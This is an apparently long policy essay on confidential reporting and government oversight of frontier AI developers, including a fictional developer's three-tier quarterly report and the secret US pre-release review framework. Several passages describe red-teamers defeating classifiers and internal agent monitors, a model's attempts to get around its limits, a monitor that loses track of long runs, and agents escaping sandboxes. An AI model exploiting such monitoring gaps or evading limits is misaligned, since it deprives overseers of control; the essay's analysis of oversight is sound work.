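A reporting channel protects a company's secrets best when it shares nothing with competitors, but other developers can't guard against a new kind of attack or copy a better safeguard if the company that discovered it keeps it secret.

Kolt and colleagues propose splitting the report in two. Facts about development, such as training techniques, computing power and planned training runs, would go only to government. Facts about risks and measures to reduce them would also go to other developers and outside experts. A report on a dangerous incident, for example, would describe what the model did but leave out its architecture, data and training methods. Rivals could get versions without the company's name. Developers would have to contribute reports to receive any, so they couldn't collect rivals' information without sharing their own.

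This split protects methods fairly well. It does much less about race signaling, because the half that rivals receive includes test results and evidence of dangerous capabilities, which can show a rival that it is behind. Removing the developer's name helps little when only a few companies could have produced the result, and the researchers acknowledge that readers may recognise a developer from its tests. Their sample list for cybersecurity also has developers describe their encryption, access controls and patching to each other, which are details a spy inside any one company would want about the others.

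Large developers already share some information this way. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange safety information, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have tried out the exchange. It covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and "capabilities of concern", which include help with weapons, hacking and the ability to act autonomously. A recipient may use what it learns only for listed safety purposes, such as improving safeguards, preparing for incidents or designing tests. The Forum says that its lawyers and engineers designed the exchange to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, and that members have made concrete security improvements because of it. It hasn't published examples, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies tell each other.

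Restrictions on use address the trade-secret objection, because a company that built a product from a warning would break the agreement, and the company that sent the warning could complain. But they can't prevent race signaling, because executives will still know that a rival's model is better than theirs when they set next year's budget.

The agreement might also conflict with a reporting law. The association argues that companies will share less if what they tell each other can trigger a duty to tell the government. A statute could avoid this by tying the duty to the discovery of a capability, so that a developer would owe the same report whether or not it had warned its peers.

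### Hiding a company in an average

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers publish summaries of the part of each filing that covers safety, evaluation and oversight, which the group considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest. The government would also publish an annual report on research automation across the industry, without figures for any one company.

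An industry average hides less than it seems to when the industry is a handful of companies. Suppose that five developers report what share of their research computing goes to work that AI systems do alone, and that the government publishes an average of 40%. A developer whose own share is 20% can subtract itself:

(5 × 40 − 20) / 4 = 45

so its four rivals average 45%. If last year's average was 30% and its own share hasn't moved, it can tell that the others have risen from 32.5% to 45%. A company that already has a good idea of two or three rivals' figures, from hiring or gossip, can come close to the last one.

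Statistical agencies face the same problem and commonly refuse to publish a total when too few firms contributed to it. For AI, the government could round the figures heavily, publish them a year late, or say only that most developers had passed some level. Even a vague statement that the industry had jumped ahead might make a lagging developer hurry somewhat, because it could imagine that any of its rivals had made the jump. A delay deals with this best, because few companies would change a training run over where their competitors stood 18 months ago.

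### What each design leaves unanswered

The blueprint mainly protects methods and numbers from competitors. It doesn't resolve the fear that a confidential report could push a government to race. Every quarter, the US government would receive measurements of how far American companies had automated their research, with nothing comparable from China. The group also hasn't chosen which office would receive the reports. A rise in the figures might only prompt some questions at a technical office in the Commerce Department, but White House officials might read it as progress in a race. The group does try to protect companies from the recipient. No developer would be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, and a separate emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Under those rules, the government would have had to go to court within 72 hours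 to maintain the 18-day suspension of Fable 5.

The clearinghouse only partly answers the security objection. Its strength is that warnings reach everyone who can act on them, but that means more copies and more readers. It also covers automated research poorly, because its list of worrying capabilities includes weapons, hacking, manipulation and autonomy, but not skill at building better AI. It isn't obvious which agency would defend against that capability.

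Kolt's group leaves race signaling unanswered, as it sends rivals the evidence most likely to alarm them.

Charnock and colleagues leave the trade-secret objection unresolved in a different way. They say that, for now, developers will decide what to publish and what to share privately. A company could therefore call embarrassing information sensitive and move it to a more restricted tier, and under the proposal no official would check the claim. Two of their smaller suggestions would leave less room for this. A developer could tell regulators immediately which models descend from which, and publish the same facts after a short delay. It could also report how it divides its computing as a normalised figure instead of raw amounts, which would show the direction of change without revealing the size of the budget.

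### Leaving the secrets in the building

Reports are hardest to steal when they never leave the developer. An examiner can visit the company, read only the material needed for the job, and take away conclusions rather than documents.

METR has worked this way with several companies, with varying levels of access. For a review of the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions in writing and in conversation. In the 2026 cross-company review, METR could use the best internal models of four developers. METR researcher David Rein had deeper access at Anthropic, where he spent three weeks attacking part of the systems that monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

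These arrangements expose different information. An examiner who reads documents learns what the company chose to write down. One who can use the model learns what it can do, including things the developer missed, but needn't learn how it was trained. One who attacks the monitors produces a list of ways to defeat them, which would be more useful to a thief than anything in a quarterly report. That list needn't leave the company's premises. The public could learn that an outsider found weaknesses and whether the company has repaired them, which is roughly what the public knows about Rein's visit.

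Governments get similar access. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American testing institutes unreleased versions of their classifiers, and the institutes' staff found prompts and ciphers that got past the classifiers. The companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. In May 2026 the American institute also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to a notice cited in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation. But the administration hasn't published the rules under which it now reviews models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the rules cover, who may read them, or whether they stop a developer from sharing a model with a foreign government, so a company may not know whether it can also have its model tested in Britain.

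O'Brien and colleagues suggested permanently placing a government auditor inside each leading company to watch its tests and see the results, and the blueprint would copy the Federal Reserve's standing teams at the largest banks. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would require developers to let independent evaluators review their models routinely, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, an article hostile to the bill, adds that the evaluators would work under the Commerce Department and that the companies might pay them. The choice of employer affects secrecy as well as independence, because a federal employee who leaks risks prison under the Trade Secrets Act, while a private evaluator who leaks mostly risks a lawsuit.

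Examiners can still remember what they learn, and an algorithmic secret is often only a few sentences long, as Helen Toner remarked. Anyone who examines four rivals, as METR did, knows things about each that the other three would want to know, and could take a job with one of them. The blueprint restricts movement between examiners and the companies they examine, which helps. But it also rotates examination teams so that they don't grow too friendly with a company, which means more people learn each company's secrets. A regulator could rotate teams and still limit this exposure by letting most examiners see only what their task requires. For example, someone who counts how many code changes people have reviewed doesn't need to see the training data.

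### One quarterly report in three versions

Suppose a fictional developer, Northfield, has an unreleased model, N4, that writes and tests changes to the company's training code. Northfield prepares a summary for the public and a confidential filing for a federal regulator. It keeps everything else in a secure room, which an examiner may visit.

| Subject | Public summary | Regulator's filing | What the examiner can see on site |
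|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | "N4 is clearly better than our public models at finding software flaws" | N4 solved 34 of 40 hacking tasks; the best public model solved 19 | The tasks, N4's attempts and the tools it used |
| Work done alone | "N4 writes and tests training code" | 22% of research computing, up from 14%; longest run without a person, 31 hours | The parts of the pipeline N4 works on, and its instructions |
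| Human review | "Experts review between 10% and 20% of N4's changes" | Five reviewers checked 1,800 of 12,000 changes | The changes and the reviewers' notes |
| Attempts to get around limits | "Monitors caught a small number, and we stopped them" | Three, with dates and a one-line account of each | Complete logs |
| Monitoring | "Automated monitors check what N4 does" | One known weakness, with a repair due in 30 days | The weakness itself: the monitor loses track of runs longer than 20 hours |

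The public column follows the four items that Charnock's group would put first. The blueprint would require Northfield to publish only the last three rows. A reader of the summary would learn that Northfield has an impressive model and uses it in its research, which is about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic have announced about their own models.

The filing is far more useful to an official because it gives the two numbers behind the public range. They show that each reviewer checked about six changes a day over the quarter's 60 working days. At that pace, Northfield would need 34 reviewers to check everything. One of the blueprint's tests for meaningful oversight is whether a supervisor can still assess each action properly given the volume of AI output, and Northfield fails it. An official could raise this without knowing anything about how N4 works.

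A thief who stole the filing would not learn the training method or how to get past the monitor, but would learn that the monitor has an unrepaired fault. Northfield might therefore prefer to say only that an examiner should visit. The thief would also see the rise from 14% to 22%, the figure most likely to make a rival hurry. Northfield could report it in ten-point bands, as a move from "10 to 20" to "20 to 30", but rises from 19% to 21% and from 11% to 29% would look the same, and the regulator has good reason to care about the difference. A secure office should have the exact numbers, while one that still circulates documents by email should probably get the bands and send someone to read the numbers on site.

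Material that a competitor could copy or a hacker could use stays in the secure room. The examiner reads the logs there, sees the fault demonstrated, and leaves with a page of conclusions but no copies. Northfield can also give the regulator a cryptographic hash of the records, like those Anthropic published for unfixed flaws, in case of a later dispute over whether it altered them. It can keep the training recipe locked away throughout, since the filing doesn't depend on it.

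On a Tuesday halfway through the next quarter, Northfield's engineers discover that N4 can now work for three days without help. Under the blueprint, the company has until the following Monday to send the regulator the new figure and say which of its own safety rules the change has triggered. The known fault makes this more urgent, because every three-day run passes the monitor's 20-hour limit. The regulator sends the examiner back that week, while the public summary doesn't change until the end of the quarter.

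## What is lost when oversight is confidential?

Northfield's filing would be secret, but anyone could read the law that required it. Since June 2026 the United States government has had a programme for examining AI models before their release, and officials have refused to publish even the document that sets out how it works. This programme is the best case for judging what is lost when oversight is confidential, but it is an extreme one, because most designs for confidential reporting would hide only what companies submit.

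### The order and the framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

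The government gets a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to trusted partners, and that release may come well before the public release that many news reports mention. A developer that plans to keep a model for its own engineers makes no such release, so the model could stay outside the framework entirely. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that was excellent at AI research but ordinary at hacking wouldn't qualify.

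A week after the signing, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI, the federal testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally.

The White House finished the framework by 1 August. Three days later it reviewed the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies and told them it would not publish it (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies had seen a draft and sent back edits. According to a September report by Axios, officials at the meeting let nobody scan or photograph the final version, so even the participants have to rely partly on memory.

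The order classifies the testing process but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that unclassified status didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Some of the framework's contents leaked anyway. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it does not clearly define a national security risk, leaves out open models (whose weights anyone can download) and divides the review among various officials instead of assigning it to one office. It also limits employees' access to a model during the review and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. These storage rules sensibly answer the security objection, and the White House could have published them in outline without helping anyone steal a model.

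### Sixty pages, all withheld

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of presidential power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments on 1 September. The group's main reason, given in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), was that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and to whom, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The group wanted a court to order the release of the unclassified records by 30 September, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

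The White House's science office quickly produced 132 pages but redacted nearly everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little more from them than the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the documents naming the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that apparently carries out the order's task of coordinating software repairs. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal.

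| What the government withheld | Pages | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, the only record offered on legal authority | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, from 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

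The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

Some of those reasons look weak. The national security exemption covers only classified information, and in August an official defended withholding the framework without claiming that it was classified. The administration may have classified it since, or the seven pages may include the classified threshold for covered models. Either would justify removing passages, but it is harder to believe that no sentence could be released safely. The companies had also edited a draft, so it is odd to treat the document as private government deliberation.

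The messages to companies are different, because officials drew the lists of trusted partners from customer lists that developers had submitted in confidence, which the exemption for business information exists to protect. But officials began sending these messages more than a month before they finished the framework, so they were deciding who should get early access before they had final rules for doing so.

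O'Brien's group wanted to copy the 2015 law for reports on dangerous capabilities. The government is now relying on that law to hide the programme's rules as well as the information companies supplied. A reporting statute would need to limit its promise of secrecy to what developers submit and state explicitly that it doesn't cover the programme's rules.

### The case for secrecy

An intelligence agency that learns a month early what a new model can break into can strengthen its own systems, and perhaps prepare attacks, before other governments know. A columnist for Semafor considers this head start the framework's real purpose and thinks any government would want to keep it private. Secrecy also makes the tests more reliable, because a developer could train a model to pass or fail hacking tasks that the NSA had published. Published tasks could also show a foreign intelligence service which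 skills worry the agency most.

These are good reasons to keep the tests and results secret for a time, but they don't justify hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but added: "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." The same article gives another defence of the secrecy, that the framework will change as the technology does. But agencies revise published rules all the time, so the framework could be published with a date and updated later.

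Companies might also share more with officials who keep the information confidential, which is the main argument for confidential reporting. But the government can publish its own rules without revealing developers' secrets, and some developers don't mind people knowing that they took part. Sam Altman said publicly that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the review "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

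The Semafor columnist suspects the government has little to hide, because companies know far more about AI safety than officials do. The leaked contents fit that suspicion. If the columnist is right, publication would embarrass the White House, and hospitals and banks would learn not to count on the review to protect them.

### Defenders who never hear

The order does direct agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The clearinghouse is also supposed to find software flaws and distribute repairs, and a hospital can install a repair without knowing which model found the flaw. For ordinary software, confidential oversight might therefore do defenders very little harm if the clearinghouse works.

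Many security weaknesses cannot be fixed quickly. In MeriTalk's *Cairncross*, the National Cyber Director said that AI is exposing security problems that organisations have neglected for decades, and pointed to old systems and end-of-life devices. A water utility that runs such equipment needs money and a year or two to replace it. Its managers could make a much better case to their board if they had a public warning, rather than a rumour, that models can now break into these machines.

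The trusted partners do get that warning. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organisations have access and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. The resilience approach depends on many institutions spotting trouble and adapting on their own. A private list protects its members and perhaps their customers, but an organisation left off by mistake can't know it has grounds to complain.

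The head start that justifies the secrecy can also work against defenders. An agency that finds a flaw can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for its own hacking. In 2017 hackers published a tool, widely attributed to the NSA, that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency had reportedly used the tool for years, and Microsoft had released a fix only a month before the leak. That May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock computers in British hospitals. Agencies would face this choice far more often with an AI model that finds thousands of flaws, and the public can't see whether the framework has any rule for deciding.

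Axios also reported that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents their models cause before release. Hugging Face announced the July breach itself, but a smaller victim might have kept quiet or never noticed.

### Mistakes nobody outside can catch

Government tests can have flaws that outsiders are good at spotting. Sayash Kapoor, the resilience advocate, gave the Associated Press an example. Testers used to judge an AI agent that books flights by checking whether it had booked the right one, but an agent can do that and still make a huge mistake along the way, so evaluators need to examine every step. If the NSA's classified benchmark checks only whether a model broke into a target, it could miss the kind of behaviour that took OpenAI's agents out of their sandbox, and outsiders like Kapoor would be unable to point out the flaw.

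When a rule is public, outsiders can point out its flaws. De Mooy criticises the threshold of 10²⁶ operations because a developer can plan a training run to stay just below it, or improve a finished model with further training that barely adds to the total. She can make that argument because legislators published the number. The NSA's threshold is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether it has a similar weakness.

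CAISI used to provide some of the material for such criticism. In August, Congress started asking why CAISI wasn't publishing its assessments, and by November it still wasn't. Britain kept its own institute more visible. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none by CAISI. American testers may have found some that the companies didn't credit, but outsiders can't check that either.

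Security agencies can work in the open when they choose to. In October, NIST (CAISI's parent institute), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, after feedback from an outside consortium, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover agents that get around their operators' controls, one of the most sensitive subjects in the framework.

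Keeping an official assessment secret does less damage once the developer releases the model, because independent researchers can run their own tests and may find what officials missed. If the model stays inside the company, the official assessment may be the only one by outsiders.

### Rules that only the largest companies have read

On 9 September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Stan (2026) explains one of their complaints in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The big companies got a preview, so they can plan releases around the review, while smaller and open-source developers mostly didn't and have to guess. Industry sources told Semafor that unbriefed companies might not volunteer because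 they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to.

This advantage is probably modest for now. Only a handful of companies train models likely to qualify, and the framework leaves out open models, which many of the smaller developers make. The choice of trusted partners could distort competition more. A security firm that gets a new model weeks before its competitors can sell better protection, and without published criteria, those competitors can't show that they deserved early access too.

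A secret process also makes it easier for officials and companies to grow close. The companies helped edit the rules, and almost no one else outside government knows whether officials follow them. Businesses also comment on ordinary federal regulations, but the public can usually read those proposals and comments. Some critics told the Associated Press they feared the testing centre's findings could be softened to suit the industry.

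The public evidence points to favouritism at least as much as to softness. The White House removed a former Anthropic researcher as head of CAISI within days of his starting in April, and two months later the government's export controls took Anthropic's best models off the market. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the arrangement "de facto licensing". If he is right, a developer's treatment could depend on its standing with the White House, and a developer that fears this has reason to tell officials less.

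There is no public evidence that reviewers have treated one company's model more leniently than another's. Outsiders could not find any, since neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or even say who took part.

Secrecy can also drive customers away from American companies. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators argued that buyers who see American models disappear after a "black-box" decision may turn to Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. That would be a problem for the resilience approach, because a bank that has switched to a foreign model does not benefit from an American review, secret or public.

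### Publishing the rules and keeping the tests secret

De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, and bases her main remedy on export controls. For decades, the government published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds at which companies needed permission to export, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the amount of training computation and the kinds of hacking skill that trigger a review, but keep the test tasks and pass marks secret. Before it finished training a model, a developer could then predict whether the model would need a review.

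Developers would be tempted to stay just under a public threshold, as De Mooy's criticism of computing thresholds implies. She would therefore use a computing threshold only to decide which models to examine, and would add tests for dangerous capabilities and checks on later changes to a model. That would solve most of the problem. The White House would have to disclose the threshold, which is reportedly classified too, but if it also published broad categories of skill, foreign governments would learn little that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't already announced about their own models.

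De Mooy would also limit the reviewers' discretion. Each review would have a maximum length and end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal, and the developer could release the model if time ran out. The American AI Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 10 November, contains a version of this deadline. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension, and the developer could generally go ahead if the government missed the deadline. The bill would make reviews compulsory, so a deadline would matter much more than it does now. Automatic release is risky because an understaffed agency could let a hazardous model through by being slow. De Mooy would require the government to invoke a specific legal power and state its reasons if it wanted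 to hold a model back longer.

### Counting reviews, and publishing late

De Mooy proposes publishing annual unclassified figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Such totals are safer than the industry averages of research automation discussed earlier, because they don't show how far ahead anyone is. With only a few reviews a year, readers would guess which companies were involved, but they could often do that from release announcements.

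Totals would be poor at revealing favouritism, however. Suppose the government reviews six models in a year and takes 15 days on average. Each review could have taken 15 days, or three models from a favoured company could have taken 5 days each and three from a company the White House dislikes 25 days each. The breakdown by company would have to go at least to Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within and reports to legislators.

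Publishing assessments after a delay would help outside experts more. CAISI could publish its results when a model is released to the public, since by then rivals and hackers can test it themselves and the government's head start is mostly over. It could hold back only flaws that nobody has fixed. Models that are never released publicly would need a fixed publication date. A delay long enough to make the results useless to a racing rival would also be too long to warn a hospital in time. Delayed publication therefore works best alongside a quick, general public warning about what defenders should prepare for, without naming the developer whose model prompted it.

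### Congress and whistleblowers

Legislators can read material that is withheld from the public. The senators who wrote in August asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, which is a practical way to divide the material. De Mooy mentions another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident.

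Notifying legislators achieves little if they can't act on what they learn, as the centre's continued silence after Congress began asking questions suggests. Under De Mooy's proposal, an agency that failed to report would have to answer to an inspector general or Congress, it would keep a public log of any exceptions, and the programme would expire after repeated failures unless Congress renewed it. Expiry is the strongest of these measures because officials would lose the early look at new models that they value. But if Congress let a useful review lapse, the public would also suffer for the agency's failure.

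All of this depends on the agency's own account of what it did, so someone inside has to be able to contradict it. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. That helps when a company hides something from the government, but if the government is hiding it, an employee who reports to the reviewing agency tells it nothing new. An official who gives classified findings to a journalist risks prosecution, but can take them to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Company staff who deal with the framework would need the same route, with protection from both their employer and the agency. They would also need access to the framework's rules to recognise when one has been broken.
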